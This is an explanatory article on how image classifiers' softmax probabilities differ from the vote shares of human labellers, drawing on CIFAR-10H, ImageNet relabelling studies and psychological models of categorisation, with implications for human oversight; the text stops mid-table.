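# How human categorisation differs from classifier probabilities, and what this means for human oversight of recognition systems

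## What do a classifier's probabilities and people's answers each measure?

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Dermatologists use classifiers to help diagnose skin lesions, and driverless cars use them to recognise what is on the road. Most modern ones are neural networks, which are very large formulas with adjustable numbers that engineers tune using pictures whose category they already know. For each new picture, the classifier produces one number per category. These numbers add up to one, as probabilities do, and engineers call them probabilities.

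If fifty people each pick a category for a picture, the fractions choosing each category add up to 1, as a classifier's probabilities do. The two sets of numbers often differ, even when the most popular human answer is also the classifier's top category. The difference matters in practice because hospitals, carmakers and others rely on people to catch recognition systems' mistakes. But the numbers come from very different procedures, so comparing them only makes sense once it is clear what each procedure measures.

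### How a classifier arrives at its numbers

A classifier first computes a raw score for each category (the technical name is a logit). Raw scores can be any size, and they can be negative. A formula called the softmax then turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the raw score for category $i$ and there are $K$ categories, the probability for category $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

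where $e$ is the constant 2.718. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a picture with scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Raising $e$ to each score gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each by their total gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The largest of these, 0.69, is the classifier's confidence.

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so subtracting ten from all three scores doesn't change them. A picture that looks a lot like a chicken and a picture that looks like nothing on the list can therefore both get a probability of 0.69 for chicken, if the gaps are the same. The formula also gives every category a probability above zero and leaves no probability for "none of these".

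A classifier learns to produce its scores by training on pictures that each have a target. The target is usually a hard label, which gives one category 1 and the others 0. CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs long used to compare classifiers, has hard labels in ten categories: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, who made the collection with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes the categories as "completely mutually exclusive". They kept automobiles and trucks separate partly by leaving pickup trucks out of both. A soft label spreads the target over several categories, for instance 0.6 shirt and 0.4 T-shirt for a blurry photo of a garment.

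Engineers then need a way to score the classifier's probabilities against the target. The standard choice is cross-entropy. With $t_i$ for the target's value on category $i$,

$$H(t, p) = -\sum_i t_i \ln p_i$$

With a hard label, every term but one is zero, so the cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled category. If the picture above is labelled "chicken", the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and if it is labelled "dog", it is $-\ln 0.10$, or about 2.30 nats. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the average cross-entropy over all the training pictures.

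With a soft label, every category in the target contributes to the cross-entropy, and the lowest possible cross-entropy is no longer zero. The classifier reaches this minimum when its probabilities match the target's proportions exactly, which for the garment are 0.6 and 0.4.

### How people's answers become vote shares

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the most useful set of human data for this comparison. It contains many people's answers for each of the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. There are 1,000 photographs from each category, and each is only 32 by 32 pixels. The team wanted soft labels that reflect what people see, and they then trained classifiers on them.

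The participants were 2,571 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They saw one picture at a time, surrounded by ten buttons, one for each category, and clicked a button "as quickly and accurately as possible", though there was no time limit. The order of the buttons differed between participants so that no category benefited from a convenient position. Each person sorted 200 pictures, 20 from each category, in about 15 minutes and was paid $1.50.

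Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images*, give more of the procedure. Participants saw the pictures enlarged to 160 by 160 pixels, with the added pixels filled in smoothly. Before the real task they had to get at least 75% right in each of three practice blocks, and they repeated any block they failed. After every 20 pictures came an attention check, a picture with an obvious answer, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on the checks. That left 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per picture, with a range from 47 to 63. (The 2020 paper counts 2,570 participants. The earlier figure fits the arithmetic better, since 2,557 people at 200 pictures each make exactly 511,400.)

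A category's vote share is the fraction of people who chose it for a picture, and the majority label is the category with the most votes. People largely agreed on most pictures. The average participant matched CIFAR-10's own label 95% of the time, and the most common confusions were between cats and dogs, horses and deer, and automobiles and trucks. Estimates differ on how many pictures drew a unanimous vote. Battleday and colleagues put it at around 34%, while *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) counts 5,607 pictures with at least some disagreement, which would leave 44% unanimous. On either count, more than half the pictures had at least one dissenting vote. However, one dissenting vote out of 51 is weak evidence, since people working fast sometimes hit the wrong button.

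CIFAR-10H uses tiny photographs partly because people make too few errors on sharp ones to give a usable signal. It shows how people's answers differ when pictures are hard to make out, so the amount of disagreement in it shouldn't be taken as typical of photographs in general.

Vote shares from small samples are imprecise. With 51 votes, a share of 0.59 has a standard error of about 0.07, so another 51 people could easily have produced 0.52 or 0.66. Shares for rare answers are even less reliable. If 2% of all possible participants would call a picture a deer, there is roughly a one in three chance that none of the 51 would.

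A vote share also leaves out how sure each person was. Suppose all 51 people think a picture is 60% likely to be a cat and 40% likely to be a dog, and each clicks the likelier answer. The vote is unanimous even though everyone was unsure. A vote can also be split when each person is quite certain. Another dataset, CIFAR-S, records each person's uncertainty directly. According to *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), CIFAR-S participants gave probabilities for up to two likely categories and ruled out those they considered definitely wrong. CIFAR-10H has many more judgments, but each is a single click.

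### One picture, worked through

In an invented example, 51 people look at a small, blurry photograph, and 30 say cat, 18 say dog and 3 say deer. Given the same photograph, a classifier assigns nearly all of its probability to cat. Nobody chooses any of the other seven categories, and the classifier gives them negligible probability.

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 18 | 3 |
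| Vote share | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Classifier probability | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 |

The usual measure of a classifier is accuracy, the fraction of pictures on which its top category matches the label. If the label is "cat", this picture counts as a success, and it would count equally if the classifier had given cat a probability of 0.59. Peterson and colleagues also use a stricter measure, second-best accuracy, which is based on whether the classifier's second choice matches people's second choice. Both are dog here, so this measure doesn't show a problem either. The classifier's probabilities and people's answers put the categories in the same order and differ only in the share each category gets.

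The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of their absolute differences. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. Here the differences are 0.392 for cat, 0.338 for dog and 0.054 for deer, which gives a distance of 0.39. About 20 of the 51 people would have to switch their answer to cat for the vote to match the classifier's output. This gap is far larger than chance in sampling would explain. If the classifier had the population's proportions exactly right, a sample of 51 votes would typically be only about 0.07 away from its output.

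Entropy describes one distribution at a time and measures how spread out it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when everything falls on one category and highest when all categories have equal shares, which for ten categories gives about 2.30 nats. The people's answers have an entropy of 0.85 nats and the classifier's probabilities 0.11. This is therefore a contested image, meaning one on which people's answers divide, but the classifier's output barely reflects that division. Entropy alone is not enough for the comparison, because a classifier that gave 0.59 to truck, 0.35 to ship and 0.06 to frog would have exactly the same entropy as the people's answers without agreeing with them on any category.

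The target determines whether this classifier has a better or worse cross-entropy than one that reproduced the vote shares. With the hard label "cat" as the target, this classifier scores 0.02 nats, which is close to perfect, and the one that reproduced the vote shares would score 0.53. If the vote shares are used as a soft label instead, this classifier's score rises to 1.81, while the other classifier would score 0.85, the lowest value possible.

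Accuracy has the same limitation on real data. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) compares two idealised predictors on CIFAR-10H. The first outputs each picture's actual vote shares. The second uses only the majority label and outputs the average vote shares of all pictures with that label, so every "cat" picture gets the same answer. The two are equally accurate when measured against the majority label, but the second has a cross-entropy 0.095 nats higher per picture, which is large compared with the votes' average entropy of 0.147 nats. People's answers therefore contain a good deal of information about the particular picture beyond its majority label, and accuracy does not measure it.

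### Vote share, chance of being correct, classifier probability

The share of people who choose an answer can differ from the chance that the answer is correct, which is the probability that it matches a fact established independently of the voters. Suppose we collected a hundred photographs on which people split 30, 18 and 3 in the same way, and learned from the owners what each animal was. Perhaps 90 would turn out to be cats, or perhaps only 40, if something about blurry pictures makes dogs look like cats to most people. The vote share of "cat" would be 0.59 in either case, so we can't work out the chance of being correct from the votes alone.

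In medicine, a laboratory can check people's diagnoses by examining tissue. Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, asked a large group of volunteers, many of them doctors, to diagnose 4,216 images of skin lesions, choosing from seven possible answers. Tissue examination had confirmed every malignant case, but some of the benign diagnoses rested on follow-up or expert consensus. A single non-expert was right 58.6% of the time on average, so the correct diagnosis received an average vote share of 58.6%. When the researchers drew eight non-expert answers per image and took the most popular, accuracy rose to 68.5%, which still left nearly a third of the images misdiagnosed.

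The link between votes and correctness also shifts with the subject. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, had about 27 volunteers identify the animals in each photograph from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, and checked the most popular answers against experts. The two agreed on 98% of images. When the most popular answer was "giraffe" it was always right, when it was "jackal" it was right 70% of the time, and when it was "aardwolf" only half the time. A larger vote share did make a correct answer more likely, so it is useful evidence. It just isn't the same number. (The experts were also judging from photographs, which makes this a weaker check than a biopsy, and they found 29 of the 3,829 images impossible to identify.)

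The classifier's probability is the output of a softmax after training on someone's labels. The formula doesn't guarantee that this probability equals the share of people who would agree with the answer, or the share of answers given with that probability that are correct. Researchers have to measure whether it matches either one.

Researchers sometimes treat these quantities as the same. Peterson and colleagues take vote shares as the best available estimate of the true probability of each category given the picture. This is a reasonable working assumption for 32-pixel photographs, since nobody can go back and inspect what was photographed. But in at least one CIFAR-10H picture, no participant chose the dataset's own label, so either all of them were wrong or the label was. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses "true label"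 for an answer drawn at random from the people who labelled the image, so for a skin lesion the "true label" can contradict the biopsy.

The distinction matters for someone checking a recognition system because operators, as Tao and colleagues point out, read the confidence as the chance of being correct. A radiologist who sees 90% on a malignant lesion may follow it up less closely. If that 90% matches neither how often such diagnoses are right nor how many colleagues would agree, the radiologist has reduced the follow-up without good reason, possibly on a case where a colleague would have disagreed.

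## Why do people sort the same image differently, and why is that hard to model?

Vote shares show how much people disagree about an image but not why. The photograph may be blurry or contain two things, the category may have no clear boundary, or someone may have clicked the wrong button. The cause matters in practice because a sharper photograph would settle whether a grey smudge is a cat, but not whether bookends are furniture.

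### The picture and the question

In CIFAR-10H, much of the disagreement arises because people can't see enough detail. Battleday and colleagues liken the low resolution of the photographs to removing information from them, and a bird and an airplane can both look like a dark shape against the sky. People who disagree about such a picture may have the same idea of what a bird is, but they are guessing what was photographed, which the photographer probably knew.

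People can also sort a clear photograph differently if it contains more than one thing. The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, that engineers have long used to train and compare classifiers. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked people to name every object they saw in 10,000 of these photographs, ten per category, and to say which was the main one.

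People can't choose sensibly from 1,000 categories, so the researchers made a shortlist for each picture. They combined the top five predictions of ten classifiers with ImageNet's own label, which gave about 14 candidates. One group of people considered each candidate separately and said whether the picture contained it. A second group then picked one label for each object from the widely accepted candidates, of which there were usually fewer than five.

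People found at least two objects from ImageNet's categories in 2,156 of the pictures, more than a fifth. In 650 of those, most people chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. For instance, some photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet) show a soldier whose uniform takes up more of the picture. Someone who answers "helmet" and someone who answers "uniform" may both be certain, and each would probably accept the other's answer. A softmax classifier has to divide its probability between the two as if only one could be right.

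The wording of the question also matters, because people can agree on a picture when asked "Is this an X?" but disagree when asked "Which of these is it?" ImageNet's creators typed category names into search engines, showed annotators grids of the results, and asked which pictures contained an object of the named category. The annotators didn't know what the other categories were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, but a non-expert who sees a terrier under the heading "American Staffordshire terrier" has little reason to object. Tsipras and colleagues found that annotators, as a group, often approved several incompatible labels for the same object.

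A person who checks a recognition system's suggested label is usually judging whether that label fits the image. When Tsipras and colleagues asked non-expert annotators to judge classifiers' predictions in this way, the annotators could hardly tell them from ImageNet's own labels, and often accepted predictions that contradicted those labels.

Other researchers have relabelled ImageNet and reached similar conclusions about how far a single label can be trusted. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new human labels for its validation set, the images set aside for testing. The original labels were no longer the best predictor of the new ones, and recent improvements in classifiers looked substantially smaller when measured against the new labels. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), which compares several of these efforts,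 estimates that about 20% of the validation set's labels are wrong. It also describes groups of identical images in which every copy has a different label. ImageNet's creators had removed duplicates only within each category because they assumed that an image could not belong to two.

### Categories with no sharp edge

People would sort some objects differently even if each were shown alone in a perfect photograph. Psychologists showed this in the 1970s, mostly with words. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family resemblances*, asked people to list the attributes of members of everyday categories. The members that people rated as the best examples tended to share the most attributes with the rest of their category and the fewest with rival categories. This suggests that belonging to a category is a matter of degree.

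People are least consistent about items near the edge of a category. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave thirty students 540 pairs of words, such as "apple" and "fruit", and asked whether the first belonged to the second, then repeated the questions about a month later. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about in-between items such as bookends. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, they also changed up to 22% of their own answers on such items. In another experiment the chapter describes, people narrowly accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and narrowly rejected sponges.

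Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 answers and found that the probability of people saying an item belonged to a category rose fairly regularly with how typical it was, along an S-shaped curve. Each person seems to compare the item with the category and say yes if the resemblance passes some threshold. If thresholds vary between people, or within one person from day to day, items whose resemblance is close to the usual threshold will get mixed answers.

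People may also use the same word for different concepts. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, use sports as an example. Two people may agree that a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about how strenuous. Verheyen and Storms call this difference in cut-offs "vagueness". Or one person may care about physical effort and the other about rules and competition, so the first would sooner call hiking a sport than darts, and the second would say the reverse. They call this difference in criteria "ambiguity".

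To separate them, the researchers had 250 psychology students judge 24 items in each of eight categories and fitted a statistical model to the answers. In the model, the chance that person $c$, who belongs to group $g$, accepts item $i$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_g(\beta_{gi} - \theta_c)}}$$

Here $\beta_{gi}$ measures how well the item meets the group's criteria, $\theta_c$ measures how demanding the person is, and $\alpha_g$ sets how steeply the chance rises as $\beta_{gi}$ exceeds $\theta_c$. Vagueness is variation in $\theta$ among people in the same group. If explaining the data takes two groups with different values of $\beta$, there is also ambiguity. The researchers estimated who belonged to which group, and how the groups differed, from people's answers alone, and added a group only when the better fit justified the extra complexity.

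Fruits, vegetables and furniture needed only one group, so differing cut-offs were enough to explain the disagreement. Fish, insects, sports and tools needed two groups, and sciences needed three. The students divided almost evenly over sports, 51% to 49%. In one group hiking had a $\beta$ of −1.25 and darts 0.38, and in the other hiking had 0.45 and darts −0.95. Pooling the groups makes people look undecided about both activities, although each group had a fairly clear preference. The groups still agreed on most things (their $\beta$ values for sports had a correlation of 0.91), so such divisions are easy to miss in ordinary conversation, and presumably in a dataset too.

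Accidental clicks can account for many dissenting votes. If each click has a 2% chance of landing on the wrong button, the chance that 51 people all click correctly is $0.98^{51}$, or about 36%. Nearly two thirds of clear pictures would then have at least one dissenter, about the same share as Battleday and colleagues found in CIFAR-10H. The actual slip rate may be lower than 2%, and some dissenters surely meant what they clicked.

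ImageNet included only pictures for which a convincing majority of people accepted the proposed label. Filtering out disagreement this way is sensible when it comes from slips, but it discards information when there is another cause. A split vote may show that a picture is hard to see, that it contains two objects, or that people mean different things by a word.

### Two theories of how people sort

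Psychologists have two main theories of how a person decides that something belongs to a category. In a prototype model, the person compares the item with an average of the category's members. In an exemplar model, the person compares it with every member they remember and adds up the similarities.

Both theories place items in a space where similar things lie close together, and both usually assume that similarity falls off exponentially with distance. If $y$ is the item, $\mu_C$ is the average of category $C$, and $d$ is distance, the prototype model gives

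$$S(y, C) = e^{-d(y,\, \mu_C)}$$

and the exemplar model, with $x$ running over the remembered members of $C$, gives

$$S(y, C) = \sum_{x \in C} e^{-d(y,\, x)}$$

A choice rule then turns similarities into the chance of each answer. With two categories it is

$$P(A) = \frac{S(y, A)^{\gamma}}{S(y, A)^{\gamma} + S(y, B)^{\gamma}}$$

The number $\gamma$ controls how decisive people are. At 1 they choose each category in proportion to its similarity, at 0 they choose at random, and at very high values they always choose the more similar one.

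The theories can predict different categories for the same item. Suppose category A has members at positions 0, 1 and 5 on a line, category B has members at 4 and 6, a new item lies at 5, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Chance of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar model | 0.007 + 0.018 + 1 = 1.025 | 0.368 + 0.368 = 0.736 | 58% |
| Prototype model | average at 2, so 0.050 | average at 5, so 1 | 5% |

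The new item is identical to one unusual member of category A, but it also matches the average member of category B. A person who remembers the unusual member leans towards A, while a person who remembers only the averages sees a perfect B. Something similar might happen with a hairless cat, which looks unlike the average cat but is easy to recognise for anyone who has seen one.

Exemplar models can represent category boundaries of almost any shape, since a few outlying members are enough to place the region around them in their category. The simplest prototype models draw a straight boundary between category averages. For decades, laboratory experiments mostly favoured exemplar models, because people could learn complicated boundaries with enough practice. Those experiments used simple artificial shapes that varied in only a few ways, so it was unclear how far the result would apply to photographs.

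When the choice rule uses the prototype model's similarities, it is a softmax whose raw scores are the distances multiplied by $-\gamma$. The probability of category $i$ is $e^{-\gamma d_i}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all categories. The difference between classifiers and people must therefore come from the scores, not from the formula that converts them into probabilities.

### Testing the theories on photographs

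Battleday and colleagues collected CIFAR-10H's judgments partly to test these theories on natural images. To measure distances between photographs, they needed to describe each one as a list of numbers, or features. They tried five kinds: raw pixels, a hand-designed summary of the edges in the picture, features from a network that had learned from pictures without labels, and features from two classifiers, AlexNet and the more modern DenseNet. The classifiers had trained on CIFAR-10's hard labels and reached 82% and 93% accuracy, respectively. The researchers used the features each classifier computes just before its raw scores.

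Some features matter more to people than others, so most of the models could stretch or shrink the space to fit people's answers. For the prototype models, distance was

$$d(y, \mu_C) = \sum_k w_k (y_k - \mu_{C,k})^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of feature $k$. The "classic" version gave every feature the same weight, the "linear" version gave each feature its own, and the "quadratic" version gave each feature a separate weight for every category. With DenseNet's 456 features, these versions had 1, 457 and 4,561 adjustable numbers, counting $\gamma$. The exemplar models compared each picture with 1,000 members of each category. As a baseline, the researchers put AlexNet's and DenseNet's own probabilities into the choice rule and adjusted only $\gamma$.

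They scored each model by log-likelihood, which adds up the log of the probability the model gave each click. The choice of features mattered far more than the choice of theory. Every model did well with features from AlexNet or DenseNet and badly with the other three kinds. In an earlier version of the paper, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the classifiers' features roughly halved the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. The number of features doesn't explain this, since the edge summary had about as many as DenseNet. Unlike the other sources of features, AlexNet and DenseNet had learned from human labels.

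With DenseNet's features, the quadratic prototype model and the exemplar model both predicted people's answers better than DenseNet's own probabilities did. The improvement came from the roughly 1,200 pictures on which people were more divided, while all three performed about equally well on the 8,800 or so where people largely agreed. The best prototype model also predicted people's second most common answer 3% more often than the baseline and 2% more often than the exemplar model.

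The comparison is uneven because the psychological models had many more parameters to fit to people's answers. The researchers applied a standard penalty for extra parameters (the Akaike information criterion), and the results changed little. They also fitted the models repeatedly, each time on four fifths of the pictures, but they then averaged the fitted values and scored the models on all the pictures, so the scores are not a clean test on unseen images. In the 2019 paper, the plain version of the prototype model, which could not reweight the features, did worse than the networks' own probabilities, so the advantage comes more from the reweighting than from the idea of a prototype. DenseNet's features contain information about where people will disagree, but its probabilities don't fully reflect it.

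The 2019 paper reported that prototype models outperformed exemplar models. The published version reports only that they perform comparably, but even that is surprising given the laboratory record. Battleday and colleagues used simulations to explain it. When items have only a few features, exemplar models come to outperform prototype models as they are given more examples of complicated categories. When items have many features, there are so many ways to separate two categories that a simple boundary does about as well. Training also shapes the features in AlexNet and DenseNet so that simple boundaries work, which favours prototype models. That training can't be the whole explanation, because the two kinds of model also performed about equally well on raw pixels.

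Singh, Peterson and colleagues (2020) built prototype and exemplar theories into the networks themselves in *End-to-end Deep Prototype and Exemplar Models for Predicting Human Behavior*. They replaced a classifier's final layer with one that measures distance to "centres" in feature space, and trained the features and centres together. One centre per category makes a prototype model, and one per training picture makes an exemplar model. The networks were trained only on CIFAR-10's hard labels, not on people's votes. The researchers then measured cross-entropy with the vote shares as the target, averaged over ten training runs for two network designs.

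| Final layer | ResNet | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| One centre per category | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Several centres per category | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| One centre per training picture | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Accuracy stayed near 90% for ResNet and 92% for All-CNN. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the average entropy of the votes, 0.147 nats, so the best network removed about half of All-CNN's avoidable cross-entropy. This result is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried many numbers of centres and reported the best. The "exemplars" are only loosely memories, since they start from training pictures and then change during training.

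In the one-centre model, the squared distance from a picture's features $y$ to a category's centre $z$ is $|y|^2 - 2\,y \cdot z + |z|^2$. The first term is the same for every category, so it cancels in the softmax. What remains is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, as in an ordinary final layer, except that here the constant depends on the weights. Singh and colleagues therefore brought the network closer to people by constraining its final layer. Loosening the constraint by letting each category have its own spread made the match worse (0.63 and 0.67 for two such versions of All-CNN, against 0.55). Battleday and colleagues had found that flexible prototypes helped, but their features were fixed, and a flexible model on top is less necessary when the network can change its own features.

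People can agree that several images all show dogs but disagree about which dog is the most typical, so typicality judgments are a different test. In *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, Inbar and Golan (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 to 33 people per category saw five images and chose the most and least typical. They combined features from each of five modern networks with a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear model like an ordinary classifier's final layer, and tested all 15 combinations on 785 categories.

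The best of the 15 combinations of model and image features was a prototype model on the features of an ImageNet classifier. It correctly predicted which of five images a person would choose as most typical and which as least typical 15.3% of the time. Guessing would give 5%, since there are 20 possible pairs of choices. Predicting each person's choices from those of the other participants gave 32.75%, which is a reasonable estimate of the best any model could do. The best combination was not reliably better than every other, although simulations showed that the 15 made distinct predictions. The linear model was the best of the three models at naming the right category, but not at predicting typicality. It gives its highest scores to extreme examples, while people's idea of a typical dog is presumably closer to the average example, which a prototype model scores highest.

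### What a split vote leaves open

Suppose 60% of people call a picture a cat and 40% call it a dog. Everyone might be unsure, so that each person would say "cat" six times out of ten if they could look afresh each time. Or 60% might be certain it's a cat and 40% certain it's a dog. If researchers collect only one answer per person, every possible result is equally likely in both cases, so asking more people won't show which is true.

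The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a human reviewer. An unsure reviewer can flag the picture as difficult. A reviewer from one of two confident camps will see no difficulty, and only a second reviewer from the other camp would bring it to light. (Annotators do often stay confident on items that split a group.)

Asking the same people again would help show whether they are all equally unsure or split into two camps with fixed answers. If each person had a 60% chance of choosing one answer and a 40% chance of choosing the other, they would repeat their own answer $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time and match a stranger's just as often. Members of the two camps would repeat their answer every time. The students in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment matched their own earlier answers considerably better than they matched each other's, but still changed many of them. Both kinds of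 disagreement were therefore probably present, although some students may have remembered their answers from a month before.

CIFAR-10H can't support this test because it has only one answer per person per picture. Verheyen and Storms didn't need repeated questions because all 250 students judged the same items, so camps showed up as patterns across many answers. That approach is much harder with CIFAR-10H because each participant sorted only 200 of the 10,000 pictures. If the pictures were assigned at random, two participants would have only about four in common, and people largely agree on most pictures.

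Nobody can observe the features that people use to sort images. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2021) review this research in *From convolutional neural networks to models of higher-level cognition (and back again)* and describe the traditional solution, which is to ask people how similar pairs of items are and then arrange the items in a space that fits the answers. For 10,000 pictures, that would mean about 50 million pairs, and the resulting space would not show where a new picture belongs. Features from a neural network are a convenient substitute, but when a model built on them fails, the cause may be the theory of categorisation or the features.

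Modest changes to the features can alter the predictions a lot. In the example with categories A and B, doubling every distance raises the exemplar model's prediction for A from 58% to 79%, and halving them lowers it to 50%. A researcher who saw 79% of people choose A could conclude that people are more decisive than expected, or that they perceive the items as further apart.

The boundary between two categories can also depend on image quality. Suppose two categories of tilted lines are equally common and both centred on upright, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees in the narrow category and 12 degrees in the wide one. Someone who sees perfectly should switch from "narrow" to "wide" at a tilt of about 5.2 degrees. If blur adds errors with a standard deviation of 5 degrees to the perceived tilt, the best switching point rises to about 8.3 degrees, because a line that looks tilted may be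 nearly upright. A line that appears to lean by 7 degrees should therefore be sorted as wide when the image is sharp but narrow when it's blurry.

People do make this kind of adjustment. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* (2025), participants with and without autism moved their boundaries outward by similar amounts as lower contrast made the stimuli harder to see. The prototype and exemplar models that Battleday and colleagues fitted had one $\gamma$ and one set of weights for all 10,000 pictures, however blurry each one was.

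Finally, researchers have to test their models against vote shares that are themselves uncertain. A share $p$ from $n$ votes has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a true share of 0.6, that is 0.07 in CIFAR-10H but 0.22 with only five votes. With five votes, the less popular category gets a majority 32% of the time, and the vote is unanimous 9% of the time. Five votes also understate disagreement on average, giving a mean entropy of 0.56 nats when the entropy of the true 60/40 split is 0.67. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 600 votes per picture.

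*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* reports that the relabelling by Beyer and colleagues also used five reviewers for each of the harder images. That is a reasonable number for finding labels that ImageNet's creators missed, which was the aim, but far too few to tell whether a classifier that gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 has overstated how many people would agree.

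## Why does cross-entropy training produce probabilities unlike people's?

Classifiers give more extreme probabilities than people do, partly because of the labels that engineers choose and partly because a large network can fit a limited number of labels perfectly. The cross-entropy formula does not itself push probabilities towards extremes. With unlimited training data, the classifier with the lowest average cross-entropy would, for each input, give each category a probability equal to the proportion of labels that name it.

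### The best possible classifier

Suppose we could collect labels for the same picture over and over from the same source, and a fraction $\pi_i$ of them named category $i$. The classifier's average cross-entropy over those labels splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i \pi_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i + \sum_i \pi_i \ln \frac{\pi_i}{p_i}$$

Cross-entropy is the entropy of the labels, which the classifier can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the classifier's probabilities equal the label proportions and positive otherwise. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the classifier reproduces the proportions in its label source.

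For the blurry cat photograph in the earlier example, the classifier's cross-entropy against the votes was 1.81 nats, of which 0.85 was the entropy of the votes. The other 0.96 nats is the divergence, which would fall to zero if the classifier's probabilities matched the votes.

Most datasets have only one label per picture, so a network has to pool pictures that look alike. If it can't tell a hundred blurry photographs apart and 59 of them are labelled "cat", it minimises cross-entropy by giving each one a 0.59 probability of being a cat. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2025) describes the ideal output as the probabilities of an observer who knows the process that generated the pictures and labels. How close a real network gets to this ideal depends on the data and how it is trained.

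### Where the labels come from

The same photograph can have quite different ideal probabilities, depending on who labels it.

| Label source | Best probabilities for cat, dog and deer |
|---|---|
| One person, chosen at random each time | 0.59, 0.35, 0.06 |
| The majority of the 51 people | 1, 0, 0 |
| The animals' owners | The fractions of such photographs that really show each animal |

Only the first source leads a classifier to output vote shares, while the owners' labels lead it to output the chance of being correct. Some datasets mix sources. The skin-lesion labels, for example, came partly from tissue tests and partly from expert consensus, so a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would output something between a medical fact and a professional opinion.

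Image classifiers are usually trained on majority labels or something close to them, as with ImageNet. A classifier trained on such labels can reach the lowest possible loss and still give probabilities very different from people's on an image that people categorise differently.

Deciding each label by a majority of more votes makes the labels more reliable, in the sense that another panel would probably choose the same ones, but it also moves the classifier's ideal probabilities further from people's answers. Suppose 60% of all possible voters would call each of a group of similar pictures a cat. If one person labels each picture, 60% of the labels will be "cat". If five people vote on each picture and the majority decides, 68% will be "cat", and with 51 people about 93% will be.

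*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) works out this effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of features (the raw score) into a probability for one of two categories. Fitting the classifier to every individual label recovers the true proportions. If it is fitted to the majority of $m$ labels instead, it still finds the right boundary between the categories, but its raw scores are too large by a factor that grows roughly as $\sqrt{m}$. Going from 4 labels per example to 100 would multiply the scores by about five.

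They also tested the prediction on real votes. One test used 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, with 39 labels per photograph, and another used 441 CIFAR-10H pictures on which at most 90% of people agreed. In both tests, classifiers fitted to all the individual labels were more accurate than those fitted to majority labels, and their probabilities were closer to the vote shares. The two kinds of classifier differed little on the whole of CIFAR-10H, as expected when people agree on most pictures.

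The theory assumes that everyone draws the boundary between categories in the same place and that their answers differ only by chance, so it doesn't describe two groups with different ideas of what counts as a sport. Cheng and colleagues also find that majority labels are more robust when the assumed model of how people answer is wrong.

The choice of labels also affects whether a classifier appears reliable. A classifier is calibrated if answers given with confidence $p$ are right a fraction $p$ of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. Tao and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data in which one cluster of points had a 70/30 split between two labels, but gave it only the majority labels. Its ECE was 3.25% when scored against majority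 labels and 6.26% against labels drawn from the split.

### Why the raw scores keep growing

With majority labels, the ideal probability for a category can be 1, but the softmax can't produce exactly 1 from finite scores. What happens during training follows from the gradient, which gives the change in cross-entropy for a small increase in each raw score. For a target $t$, cross-entropy is $\ln \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_i t_i z_i$, so

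$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i - t_i$$

The gradient is simply the probability minus the target. Training changes the network so that scores with a negative gradient rise and scores with a positive gradient fall. For the cat photograph, the direction depends on the target:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
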